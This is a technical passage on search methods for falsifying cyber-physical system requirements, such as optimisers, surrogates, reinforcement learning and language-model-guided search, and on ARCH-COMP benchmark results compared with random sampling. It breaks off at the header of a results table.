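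$p$ can be tiny even when the failure is easy to describe. Suppose a car exceeds its speed limit only if four consecutive throttle values are all above 95, on a scale from 0 to 100. Flooring the pedal causes this failure, but four uniformly drawn values have only a $0.05^4$ chance of all being above 95, or 1 in 160,000. Some tools therefore try extreme values first. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, start their searches with a "corners-random" strategy, which picks the lowest or highest allowed value at each control point. With ten control points there are 1,024 such inputs, few enough to try all of them, but they can't reveal a failure that requires an intermediate value, such as a half-open throttle.

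An optimiser with only Boolean verdicts can't improve on this, because the first run that scores differently from the rest is already the counterexample.

Whether searching with a robustness value does better than random draws depends on the value's landscape, in which the value is the height above each point of the input space and failing inputs lie below zero. The height has to differ between passing inputs and slope down towards a failure from a region much larger than the failing region itself. Suppose failing inputs again make up 0.0001 of the space, but a downhill search reaches them from anywhere in a surrounding basin that covers 5% of it. If each descent takes 50 simulations, a budget of 1,500 allows 30 descents from random starting points, and the probability that at least one starts in the basin is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. If the basin is no larger than the failing region,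 the probability falls to 0.3%, far below the 14% from random draws, because the other 49 simulations of each descent stay close to a starting point that doesn't lead to a failure.

When robustness guides the search poorly, engineers sometimes adjust the objective by hand. ATheNA, one of the tools in the report by Khandait and colleagues, minimises a weighted average of the robustness value and a second score that an engineer writes for the specific system. For the requirement that the car stay below 120, the second score rewards high throttle and low brake and has 60% of the weight. For two requirements on gear changes, robustness has a weight of zero, so the search uses only the engineer's score. A drawback is that the developers worked out these scores by reverse-engineering each model.

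### Simulated annealing and CMA-ES

*Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (Ernst, Hasuo and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual falsification tool as working in two phases. It first simulates a batch of mostly random inputs, chosen without regard to robustness. An optimiser then uses the robustness values so far to choose each new input. For example, if a higher throttle has tended to raise the peak speed, the next input has an even higher throttle.

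Simulated annealing keeps one current input and proposes a random change to it. If the change lowers the robustness value, the search accepts it. If the change raises the value by $\Delta$, the search still accepts it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ shrinks during the search. For example, the search accepts a rise of 4 about 67% of the time at $T = 10$ and about 2% of the time at $T = 1$. It can therefore escape a shallow local minimum early on and settle into a minimum later.

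CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of inputs from a normal distribution over the input space and ranks them by robustness. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the inputs with the lowest robustness and stretches the distribution in their direction. If those inputs combine high throttle with low brake, the next batch spreads out further in that direction.

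Simulated annealing and CMA-ES do not need gradients and can handle jumps in the robustness value, but both rely on low values being a sign of lower values nearby. The size of an STL margin depends on the units, which affects the two methods differently. For a requirement with a single predicate, changing the units does not affect CMA-ES, because it uses only the ranking of candidates. It does change the search in simulated annealing, which compares the change in robustness $\Delta$ with the temperature $T$.

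The choice of optimiser matters a good deal in practice. In *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018) compared CMA-ES and simulated annealing with a version of Nelder–Mead, which moves a small cluster of trial points towards lower robustness. Nelder–Mead explored very little and quickly got stuck in local minima that were not failures. On one fuel-control requirement, random sampling found a failure in all ten trials, simulated annealing in six, CMA-ES in three and Nelder–Mead in none.

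These methods can still work when the controller is a neural network with smooth activation functions, though the network can make the slope of the robustness value steep or bumpy. A camera-based detector is more of a problem because it typically reports an object only if a confidence score passes a threshold, so its output can stay the same over a wide range of lighting and then change abruptly. Where the robustness value is flat, simulated annealing accepts every proposal and moves at random, and CMA-ES can't rank its candidates because they are all tied.

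### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation spends more computation on choosing each input in order to run fewer simulations. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that gives, for every untested input $x$, a predicted robustness $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. One common rule is to simulate next whichever input minimises

$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x),$$

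where $\kappa$ sets how much the search values uncertainty. With $\kappa = 2$, an input with a prediction of 4 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 3. An input with a prediction of 6 and an uncertainty of 4 scores −2, so the search tries the second one, although its prediction is worse.

The predictions depend on a kernel, a function that sets how strongly the values at two inputs should agree given the distance between them. The usual kernels assume that robustness varies continuously and fairly smoothly with the input. They also need a low-dimensional input space, because in a high-dimensional one almost every input is far from all the tested ones, and the test results give little information about it. Kötz and colleagues also criticize these methods for scaling poorly with the number of input parameters.

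The learned detector from the glare example, whose range collapses when glare exceeds 0.70, shows both the strength and the weakness. After runs at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, all with a robustness of +30, the predictions are flat, but the uncertainty is highest near 1.0. The search goes there next and finds the failure. Had the detector failed only between 0.45 and 0.47, the model would have predicted about +30 there with great confidence, because its neighbours on both sides scored +30. (Part-X, a relative of this method that splits the space into subregions and fits a separate model in each, assumes only that robustness is locally continuous.)

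### Tree search over input segments

What the system does at 5 seconds can't depend on the input at 10, but the methods so far ignore this and treat an input signal as an unordered list of numbers. Ernst and colleagues use the order by building the signal in stages. They search for the value of the first segment that gives the lowest robustness, fix it, then do the same for the second segment, and so on. With five segments and ten candidate values for each, there are 50 candidates to try instead of 100,000. The search can miss failures that occur only when an early segment has a value that didn't give the lowest robustness at that stage.

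Monte Carlo tree search, familiar from computer Go, keeps more than one beginning alive. In the version of Zhang and colleagues, the tree has one level per segment, and each branch stands for a region of input values, such as "throttle in the upper half, brake in the lower half". Each node $w$ stores its visit count $N(w)$ and the lowest robustness $R(w)$ found beneath it. When all the branches at a node have been opened, the search follows the branch $a$ with the highest value of

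$$\left(1 - \frac{R(wa)}{R_{\max}}\right) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(w)}{N(wa)}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest $R$ in the tree. The first term favours low robustness and the second favours neglected branches. For example, take $c = 0.2$, $R_{\max} = 40$ and a node with 12 visits. A branch with $R = 12$ and four visits scores 0.92, while one with $R = 18$ and a single visit scores 1.00. The search takes the second, even though it has looked worse so far.

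At each new node, the program runs a short hill-climbing search, such as CMA-ES, that must stay within the regions on the path so far but can choose the later segments freely. The lowest value it finds becomes the node's $R$ and is passed up the tree. If the tree budget runs out before the program finds a failure, the program runs a longer search focused on the most promising path.

Zhang and colleagues designed one transmission requirement to be hard to falsify with plain hill climbing. The car violates it if it reaches a speed of 100 and is then down to 65 in the last second of a 30-second run. CMA-ES alone found a violation in four of ten trials, and the other two optimisers found none. With tree search added on top, all three succeeded in seven or eight trials, though the successful CMA-ES searches took almost four times as long.

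The tree search can handle jumps in robustness between regions because it searches each region separately. Within a region, it has the same requirements as hill climbing. The method also assumes that a few coarse regions per segment are enough, because the number of branches grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of two inputs gives four branches at each node, and doing so for ten inputs gives 1,024. The method also suits camera-based systems poorly, because light, weather and vehicle model often stay constant for the whole run, leaving no sequence of choices for the tree to organise.

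### Fit, search, check, refine

When a single simulation takes hours, it makes sense to search a cheap imitation of the simulator and use the real one only to check the result. Most surrogate methods follow the same loop:

1. Simulate a few inputs.
2. Fit the surrogate model to the results.
3. Search the surrogate for the input with the lowest predicted robustness.
4. Simulate that input. If its real robustness is negative, stop.
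5. Otherwise, add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

In a constructed example, a pedestrian steps into the road $x$ seconds into the run, where $x$ is between 0 and 10. The car comes closest to the pedestrian when $x = 6.4$, and the simulator's robustness value, in metres, is $6 - 6.1\,e^{-((x-6.4)/2)^2}$. The search has no access to this formula. Counterexamples, where the robustness is negative, lie between about 6.14 and 6.66 seconds, or 5% of the range. The surrogate is a parabola through the lowest point so far and the nearest tested point on each side. Starting runs at 0, 5 and 10 seconds give robustness values of 6.00, 2.26 and 5.76 metres.

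| Round | Bottom of the parabola (s) | Predicted robustness | Simulated robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.08 | 2.26 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 6.98 | −0.38 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 6.84 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 6.36 | −0.12 | −0.10 |

The loop finds a failure on its seventh simulation, while random draws would need about 19 on average. In round 2 the surrogate predicts a violation that the simulator doesn't confirm. Such spurious counterexamples are the reason for step 4. The run still helps the search, because it corrects the parabola where it wrongly predicted a violation. If the dip were a tenth as wide, all three starting runs would score 6.00 and the parabola would be a flat line with no minimum.

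Real tools use richer surrogates, which approximate either the robustness value or the system. DTFal, as Khandait and colleagues describe it, approximates the robustness value with a decision tree, which splits the input space into boxes and predicts one value for each. DTFal picks a box with a negative prediction or, if there is none, the box with the prediction closest to zero, and simulates inputs from that box. A tree handles jumps in robustness well because a split can fall exactly on one. But it can only place a split where it has samples on both sides, so the search must first sample the far side of a jump by chance. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) pairs this method with a neural-network surrogate, which it searches with techniques used to fool image classifiers.

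*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) presents OGAN, which replaces the search in step 3 with a second network. The first network learns to predict robustness, and the second learns to turn random noise into inputs for which the first predicts a violation. Peltomäki and Porres acknowledge that the process can get stuck in local minima. They also assume a deterministic system, which rules out a driving simulator whose traffic or sensor noise varies from run to run.

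ARIsTEO imitates the system instead. In the competition it used an ARX model, which computes the next output from recent outputs and delayed inputs:

$$y_t = a_1 y_{t-1} + a_2 y_{t-2} + b_1 u_{t-2} + b_2 u_{t-3}.$$

The tool simulates the original system once, fits the coefficients of a linear equation to the result, and runs S-TaLiRo on the equation. Because the equation is linear, it can't represent a gear change or a network that responds to the same error differently in different states. Refitting helps only to the extent that a linear equation can describe the system's behaviour near the failure.

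Koopman surrogates extend linear models to nonlinear systems by adding quantities to the state. Suppose $x$ shrinks by a factor $a$ at each step and $y$ changes by an amount proportional to $x^2$. The system is nonlinear in $x$ and $y$, but if the state includes $x^2$ as a third quantity, which shrinks by a factor $a^2$, every update is linear. An exact solver can then find the surrogate's least robust trajectory without getting stuck in local minima. Kötz and colleagues point out that for most nonlinear systems no finite set of added quantities makes the linear model exact, and that systems with several resting points are hard to fit.

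FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine instead of searching a continuous robustness landscape. It allows only a few input values, such as a throttle of 0, 50 or 100, and a model checker then looks for a violating sequence. Jumps in robustness do not hinder the method, but it ignores some of the behaviour between time steps, so the competition's validator rejected some of its counterexamples.

The surrogates that imitate the system work only if they can predict its outputs from a short history and a few inputs. This may be possible for a neural-network controller if the plant is simple. A camera image has far too many values for any of these surrogates, so a tester would have to replace it with a few scene parameters and hope that the detector's errors depend on them regularly.

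### Learned dynamics and optimal control

Kötz and colleagues go further than a linear model and build a surrogate with usable gradients. Their system under test is a magnet floating above a coil, with a neural network controlling the coil's current. The input is a reference position, and two of the three requirements are, roughly, that whenever the magnet strays too far from the reference, it must settle again within 2 seconds.

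The first step fits a neural ODE, a differential equation in which a small neural network gives the rate of change of the state:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f_{\text{known}}(x,u,t) + f_\theta(x,u,t).$$

Engineers can put known physics into the first term, so that the network learns only the remainder. The experiments set this term to zero for a fair comparison. The second step, symbolic regression, searches for a short formula that approximates the network. It builds formulas from arithmetic, exponentials, sines and cosines, and keeps the one whose simulated trajectories are closest to the data. The formula is a little less accurate than the network, but a solver can differentiate it exactly and quickly.

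The third step is an optimal control problem. The unknowns are the input and the state at every time step, the formula ties each state to the one before, and the solver minimises robustness. Since gradient methods need a smooth objective, the minimum gives way to

$$\min(a_1,\dots,a_m) \approx -\frac{1}{k}\log\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-k a_i},$$

with a similar formula for the maximum. The approximation is exact only as $k$ grows without limit, and Kötz and colleagues use $k = 2$. At that setting, a run with a margin of +1 at each of 181 samples gets a smoothed minimum of about −1.6, which looks like a violation. So the final step matters here too: the simulator runs the proposed input, and if the requirement holds, the trajectory joins the training data.

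With a budget of ten simulations, the method found violations of both settling requirements in all ten trials, after an average of 3.0 simulations for the first and 2.4 for the second. It found violations of the third requirement, which describes the first three seconds in more detail, in six of ten trials. The tool with a Koopman surrogate violated the third requirement in every trial but needed more than 160 simulations on average. Kötz and colleagues did not count cases where the solver stopped without finding a solution but its last input happened to violate the requirement.

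Part of the saving may come from solving an easier problem. Kötz and colleagues let the input change freely at every time step, while the 2026 competition rules require jumps in the reference to be at least 3 time units apart. The counterexamples to the settling requirements switch the reference so rapidly that the magnet never has time to settle.

This family of algorithms places the strictest conditions on the system, which must have smooth dynamics and a low-dimensional state that the tester can observe. The magnet benchmark shows that a system with a neural-network controller can meet these conditions. Kötz and colleagues chose it because it was the only benchmark with several requirements and no switching between modes. A detector that drops an object from one frame to the next violates the conditions, and the formula would smooth over the event that causes the crash.

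### Reinforcement learning and causation rewards

The remaining algorithms choose the input while the simulation is running. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a learning program called an agent observes the system's output, picks the next input value, and receives a reward after the simulator advances by one step. At the end of the run, the algorithm checks the whole trajectory. If it finds no violation, it starts another run with what the agent has learned. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for reacting to the system. This suits traffic, where a dangerous driver responds to what the ego vehicle does. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, by Chang, Vargas and colleagues, applies reinforcement learning to that setting.

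Robustness is difficult to use as a reward. If the agent gets one robustness value at the end of a run with 20 input segments, it can't tell which segment was responsible. Computing robustness on the run so far gives a value at every step, but for an "always" requirement that value is a running minimum, so it can never rise. In the car-following run with gentle braking, the gap margins were 7, 4, 1.5, 0.7 and 2.7 metres. The running minimum is 7, 4, 1.5, 0.7 and 0.7, so the last step gets the same value as the one before, although the cars are moving apart.

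CRLFal, which Sauvik Gon, Atanu Kundu and Rajarshi Ray entered in the 2026 competition, rewards the agent with a different quantity. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, define the violation causation distance, which measures how far the signal's value at the current instant is from contributing to a violation. For a plain "always" requirement it is just the current margin, so the sequence above ends in 2.7. For nested formulas it takes more work. One of their examples requires a car to start slowing within 5 time units whenever its speed exceeds 10, and the car fails to do so. At time 30, with the car still not slowing, the distance is −3. At time 35, with the car now slowing, it is +5, whereas the running robustness stays negative for the rest of the run. No information is lost, because the lowest causation distance up to any moment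 equals the usual upper bound on the robustness the run can still reach. (Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications*, use causation for the opposite purpose, to train controllers that meet their requirements.)

CRLFal trains two networks with these rewards. The actor maps the system's current output to the next input, and the critic estimates the total future reward of giving that input in that situation. Training shifts the actor towards inputs with higher estimated reward, so the method needs gradients of the critic but not of the simulator. The search stops at the first counterexample or after 100 simulations.

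This makes the search depend less on the shape of the robustness landscape, since the agent can learn from every step of a run that passes. But the critic still has to generalise from inputs it has seen to similar ones, and a sudden flip in a detector's output makes this harder. The method also assumes that the current output contains the information the agent needs. This assumption can fail for a driving system that tracks objects over several camera frames, because the system has a memory. Two moments with identical positions and speeds can lead to different behaviour if the tracker has already lost a pedestrian in one of them.

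## Benchmark trials against random sampling

Every year, the falsification category of ARCH-COMP compares tools from most of these families on the same benchmark models. Eight took part in 2026: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal, FalCAuN, FlexiFal (the package that contains DTFal), ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo (the Python version of S-TaLiRo). Khandait and colleagues list the results beside a baseline of uniform random sampling, which uses only the pass-or-fail verdict. They name no winner because every tool does badly on some of the benchmarks.

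### How the trials work

Each team runs its tool ten times on each requirement, on its own machines, with at most 1500 simulations per search. The falsification rate is the number of those ten searches that find a counterexample. The results also include the mean number of simulations over successful searches only, so a tool can have a low mean even if most of its searches fail. On one requirement for a neural-network controller, ARIsTEO has a mean of 25 and the baseline a mean of 39, but ARIsTEO succeeded in three searches and the baseline in all ten. With only ten searches per requirement, a gap between 10 and 8 successes could easily be luck, but a gap between 0 and 8 almost certainly isn't.

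The teams submit their counterexamples, and Khandait runs each input through a separate checker. It tests whether the input stays in the allowed range, whether the run breaks the requirement, and whether the reported robustness value agrees with the verdict. The checker doesn't verify how many simulations a tool needed, so those counts are self-reported. It wrongly rejected some fuel-control inputs because a throttle value just under the limit of 61.2 had been rounded up to 61.2 in the exported file. It also rejected several counterexamples for the neural-network controller that a manual inspection found correct, according to Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. The checker's developer had left the competition, and nobody had time to find the bug.

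The trials use two input formats. With free inputs, each team decides how to describe the signals, for example by a few control points with smooth interpolation. With restricted inputs, the signal is piecewise constant and changes only at fixed, evenly spaced points. CRLFal and FlexiFal support only restricted inputs, so their entries in the free-input results are copied from their restricted-input results. ForeSee's entries for the transmission and for a line of five cars are also the same in both formats. The fair baseline for all these entries is random sampling with restricted inputs.

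### Where guidance helps and where it does not

The table gives the falsification rate out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. The requirements are:

- AT1: the car's speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds.
- AT2: the engine speed stays below 4750 for the first 10 seconds.
- AT51: after a shift into first gear, the gearbox stays there for 2.5 seconds.
- AT6b: if the engine speed stays below 3000 for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 50 for the first 8.
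- CC2: from any moment in the first 70 seconds, the last two of five cars are at least 15 apart at some point in the next 30.
- CC4: from any moment in the first 65 seconds, the same two cars begin, within 30 seconds, a five-second stretch at least 8 apart.

| Requirement | Inputs | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | Ψ-TaLiRo | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | restricted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
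| CC4 | restricted | 0 | 0 | 1 (557) | 1 | 8 (523) | 8 (44) | – |
| AT2 | free | 10 (8) | 10 (17) | 10 (179) | 10 (10) | – | – | – |
| AT2 | restricted | 10 (19) | 10 (22) | 10 (83) | 10 (14) | 7 (52) | 10 (21) | 10 (1) |
| CC2 | restricted | 10 (12) | 10 (11) | 10 (84) | 10 (15) | 0 | 10 (4) | 10 (1) |
| AT6b | free | 10 (251) | 0 | 8 (280) | 9 | – | – | – |
| AT6b | restricted | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 6 | 10 (252) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
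| AT51 | free | 1 (923) | 0 | 5 (390) | 0 | – | – | – |
| AT51 | restricted | 10 (21) | 10 (14) | 10 (86) | 10 (10) | 10 (34) | 10 (41) | 10 (36) |

(Ψ-TaLiRo has one success on CC4 with a mean of 1387.3 simulations. A single search can't take a fractional number, so its means seem to include failed searches, and the table omits them where it missed some.)

AT1 shows the benefit of guidance most clearly. Ten random searches of 1,500 simulations each found no violation in 15,000 simulations, which suggests that fewer than one input in 5,000 fails. Failures are rare because even full throttle throughout takes the car only to 120.2, just above the limit, as in the earlier example. But more throttle early on raises the peak speed, so the margin shrinks steadily as inputs approach the small failing region. CRLFal finds a violation in about 31 simulations and ForeSee in about 470.

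ARIsTEO and ATheNA also use the robustness value on AT1, and they found nothing, like the baseline. The most direct evidence that the search matters as much as the number comes from within Ψ-TaLiRo. Its main entry, a Bayesian optimiser, failed on AT1 in all ten searches with free inputs. Part-X belongs to the same toolbox and works from the same robustness values, and it succeeded in all ten after about 35 simulations. (The main entry had a handicap, since it shared one budget of 1500 among all ten transmission requirements.)

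On CC4, random sampling failed in both formats, while ForeSee and CRLFal each succeeded eight times. FalCAuN reported ten successes with free inputs, but the checker did not confirm them.

ForeSee also outperformed random sampling on AFC27, a fuel-control requirement that limits the error in the air-fuel ratio after a sharp change in throttle. Random sampling with restricted inputs never violated the requirement, while ForeSee violated it every time, after 2.5 simulations on average. A search that ends at its second or third simulation has had almost no robustness values to learn from, so ForeSee's advantage must come mostly from which inputs it tries first. Ψ-TaLiRo samples 100 points before its optimiser starts, and it typically violated the requirement at simulation 101. Both results would make sense if the failures lie at the extremes of the throttle range, which uniform draws rarely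 approach and optimisers often try early.

AT2 needs no guided search, because random sampling finds a violation within 8 simulations on average with free inputs. Guided searches can take longer or miss the failure altogether. ATheNA took 179 simulations, and ForeSee failed in three of ten searches with restricted inputs. ForeSee did worse on CC2, where it found no violation in any of its ten searches, although about one random input in twelve violates the requirement.

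Ψ-TaLiRo averaged 10 to 15 simulations on the easy requirements with restricted inputs. Its optimiser starts choosing points only after the first 100, so it did not contribute to this apparent speed.

On AT6b with free inputs, the baseline succeeded in all ten searches and ARIsTEO in none. ARIsTEO's linear surrogate can't represent a gear change, which may be the reason. The exact figure deserves little weight, though, because ARIsTEO had succeeded five times in 2025 with the same stated settings. On two closely related requirements it fell from ten successes to none, and neither competition report explains the change. Results in the restricted trials varied less and also favored the baseline, which succeeded ten times, compared with six for ARIsTEO in 2025 and four in 2026.

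### The input format can matter more than the objective

On AT51, random sampling succeeded in one of ten trials with free inputs and in all ten with restricted inputs, and the mean number of simulations fell from 923 to about 20. ARIsTEO and Ψ-TaLiRo each went from no successes to ten. Changing the input format affected results on this requirement at least as much as any change of search method.

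The likely explanation is how the gearbox responds to sudden inputs. The car violates AT51 only if it shifts into first gear and leaves it again almost at once. Sudden jumps in throttle and brake can cause this, and the restricted format changes inputs only in such jumps. Smooth interpolation between a few control points rarely produces the same sequence. Teams could also choose step signals in the free trials, and one that did would probably have found AT51 easy there too.

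Restricting the inputs can also have the opposite effect. For the corresponding requirement on second gear, it raised the baseline's mean from 4 simulations to 74.

Comparing results across input formats can make a tool look much better than it is. On AT51, CRLFal's copied result is ten successes, while the baseline with free inputs had one. But CRLFal used restricted inputs, and with those the baseline also succeeded ten times, using half as many simulations as CRLFal.

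ATheNA succeeded five times on AT51 with free inputs, the best result in 2026 of any tool that really ran with free inputs. It did this without using the robustness value, because on this requirement it follows only its hand-written score. The same approach never succeeded on fourth gear, where random sampling succeeded three times and ARIsTEO ten.

### The neural-network benchmarks

Most of the competition's models have conventional controllers. Two exceptions are the levitating magnet described earlier and a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs.

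The main magnet requirement, NN, is the 2-second settling requirement from before. The guided tools all had the same robustness value to work with:

| Inputs | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | Ψ-TaLiRo | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 10 (39) | 3 (25) | 10 (198) | 10 (367) | 10 (73) | – |
| Restricted | 10 (277) | 10 (129) | 10 (53) | 10 (76) | 10 (127) | 10 (158) |

With free inputs, random sampling beat every guided tool in this table. With restricted inputs, which here means a reference signal of exactly three constant pieces, every guided tool beat random sampling. Someone who saw only one of the two rows could come away with either conclusion about guidance and neural-network controllers. (At least half of Ψ-TaLiRo's restricted searches ended within its first 100 points, so its optimiser deserves less credit than the row suggests.)

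NNx is the requirement on the magnet's first three seconds. With restricted inputs, random sampling found a violation in eight of ten searches, after 457 simulations on average. ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo found one in all ten, with averages between 142 and 228 simulations, and ForeSee found none. Guidance gave a moderate advantage here, but it depended on the tool.

The condenser requirement, SC, requires the pressure to stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds into the run. None of the five tools tried on it with free inputs in 2026 found a violation. FReaK, a tool with a Koopman surrogate that did not take part in 2026, found one in every search in 2025, after 45 simulations on average, so violations do exist. The results show that this network is hard for most guided tools, but they don't show how those tools compare with random sampling, because nobody ran random sampling on SC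 with free inputs.

Both networks read a few numbers, not camera images. Even these simple loops do not give guidance a consistent lead.

### Language models as search programs

GLLMPro and LLM-Falsifier both use a language model to choose the inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier on 21 of the same requirements with free inputs. Its loop starts with no simulations. A program extracts the input names and ranges from the model file and puts them in a prompt with the STL formula. The language model returns one input as a list of numbers for the control points. The simulator runs it, and a monitor computes the robustness value. If the value is positive, the result goes into the next prompt, which keeps the ten latest attempts in chronological order.

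Each attempt also comes with the output values at a few times and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness value. For "speed stays below 120", this is the moment of peak speed. The critical time is harder to find for nested formulas, such as the requirement that from every moment in the first 10 seconds, a signal $x$ must be at least zero at some point between 1 and 3 seconds later. In one example, the outer "always" has its lowest value at 2 seconds, but that value comes from the signal at 3 seconds, so the critical time is 3 seconds. Lowering the signal slightly there reduces the robustness value from 0.6 to 0.54, while a change at 2 seconds would not have reduced it.

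Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues rank tools by falsification rate, then by mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements against the 2025 competition tools, including two ties. On six of them, including AT1 and AT2, its first input was a counterexample in all ten searches. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the first input was also a counterexample in one AT1 trial, where the model's recorded reasoning was "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

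The language model search found no violations of AT51, AT54, SC or NNβ, a variant of the magnet requirement with a looser tolerance. AT51 and AT54 are the versions for first and fourth gear. Because gears are whole numbers, their robustness value stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 and doesn't show the language model which inputs are closer to a violation. The search found a violation of the main magnet requirement once, after 97 simulations.

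To save money, LLM-Falsifier stopped after 100 simulations, against 1500 for the competition tools, so some of its failed searches might have succeeded with more simulations. This is plausible for CC4, where five of its searches succeeded and FReaK, the best tool on that benchmark, needed 177 simulations on average. The cap poorly explains the failures on the magnet, however, because a random sampler that needs 39 simulations on average would find a violation within 100 about 93% of the time, if it drew from the same kind of signal.

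The published comparison unfairly favours guidance by listing zero successes for random sampling on NNβ, NNx, SC and the ground-collision system of an F-16 jet. In the 2025 competition report, Khandait and colleagues state that nobody assessed random sampling on those four with free inputs, so the zeros are missing data. Even the best conventional tools don't always beat random sampling. On CC5, another requirement for the five cars, the best 2025 tool needed 31.4 simulations and random sampling needed 28.5.

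### How much the number itself contributes

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see what each contributed. These trials used a smaller model, gpt-5-nano. The barest prompt gave only numbered, unnamed inputs and the robustness value of each attempt. The next version added the input names and the formula, the third added output values, and the last added the critical time.

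| Requirement | Bare scores | Names and formula | Output values | Critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| NNx | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| AT6b | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
| CC5 | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |
| CC4 | 0 | 3 (32.0) | 3 (50.0) | 0 |

On AT1, nearly all the improvement comes from the signal names. A language model that reads "throttle", "brake" and "speed" can work out a counterexample before any simulation has run. The same holds for every success at the first attempt, so the robustness value played no part in choosing the falsifying input on six of the 14 winning requirements. The monitor only had to confirm the violation, and a Boolean check would have been enough for that.

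On NNx, the first input the language model generates from the bare prompt breaks the requirement every time, even though that prompt contains neither names nor a formula. Neither the score nor any understanding of the system can be responsible. Presumably the model's default output, perhaps a constant signal, happens to be a counterexample.

Feedback matters more on AT6b. To violate it, the car has to go fast early while the engine turns slowly, and the names alone are not enough to find that balance. Adding output values to the prompt cut the mean from 51 simulations to 14, and adding the critical time cut it to 9. The critical time comes from the same minima and maxima as the robustness value, so STL's quantitative semantics can give a search useful information beyond the robustness value itself. More context did not always help. On CC5, the scores alone beat every richer prompt, and on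 CC4, adding the critical time returned the success rate to zero, though this may be chance because no prompt had more than three successes.

Every version of the prompt includes the robustness value, so the trials measure how much names and trajectories help once that value is given, but not how much the value itself helps. Measuring the value's contribution would have required a version with names, the formula and output values, but only "pass" or "fail" for each attempt. That version would probably do just as well on AT1. Its performance on AT6b is hard to predict, because the language model could estimate the margin from the outputs on its own.

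Familiarity may also affect the results, since the benchmarks have been public for years and a language model's training data may have included the transmission example. The bare prompt mostly guards against this because it contains no details that identify the example.

GLLMPro, entered by Ali Kaya and Ivan Porres, uses a larger model (GPT-5), requests up to eight inputs at a time, and has the full budget of 1500 simulations. A filter removes malformed, repeated or forbidden proposals before simulation, and these don't count towards the budget. Its strengths are similar. It broke AT1 and AT2 on the first simulation in every search, and a pacemaker requirement after about 5 simulations. Random sampling broke the pacemaker requirement in only six of ten searches and needed 576 simulations. GLLMPro also broke NNβ, which LLM-Falsifier had failed to break, in all ten searches, though with restricted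 inputs and more time.

On CC5 the order reversed. GLLMPro succeeded in seven searches with a mean of 251 simulations, while random sampling succeeded in all ten with a mean of 37. Both methods succeeded every time on the fourth-gear requirement, but GLLMPro needed 161 simulations and random sampling needed 48. When the names don't suggest an answer and the scores are flat, a search that keeps refining its own guesses can do worse than random sampling.

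### Why these comparisons do not isolate the robustness value

A tool's lead over random sampling reflects every difference between the two, not only the robustness value. The tool may also use a different input format, different first inputs, a surrogate model, a hand-written score, or knowledge of what a word like "throttle" means. Tuning also affects the comparison. The FlexiFal team chose the size of its starting data set by trial and error, aiming for the smallest that still gave successful searches, and the tool's score doesn't include the simulations used to make that choice.

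A clean test would replace only the robustness value with the Boolean verdict, keeping the program, starting points, input format and budget the same. All passing runs would then tie, so most optimisers would drift. A drifting optimiser stays near where it started, so uniform random sampling can't substitute for this control. A further test could use another graded score, such as the smallest gap between two cars at any time. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from having a graded score at all rather than from STL's way of computing one. The competition includes neither test.

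### One algorithm with and without robustness

*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) comes closest to a clean test of robustness guidance. It introduced FalCAuN and ran it on the automatic transmission with and without that guidance. Both versions learn a finite-state machine that approximates the simulator, use a model checker to search the machine for a violation, and check any violation in the simulator. If the model checker finds none, the program looks for an input on which the machine and simulator disagree, and uses the disagreement to improve the machine.

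The three versions use the same learning algorithm, model checker, four-hour limit and inputs, and differ only in how they look for disagreements between the car and the machine. One draws input sequences at random. The other two search for sequences with low robustness, because if the machine can't violate the requirement, any violation by the car is also a disagreement. One of these uses hill climbing, which keeps the five best of each batch of random variations. The other uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 150 sequences and also recombines them. Throttle and brake are each set to either zero or their maximum at each of 30 steps.

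Waga tested families of similar requirements with different thresholds. The table gives the number of requirements broken, averaged over ten runs. It also includes results for random sampling without learning and for Breach, which minimised robustness with CMA-ES for up to 15 minutes per requirement.

| Requirements (number) | Plain random | Breach | Learning, random | Learning, hill climbing | Learning, genetic |
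|---|---|---|---|---|---|
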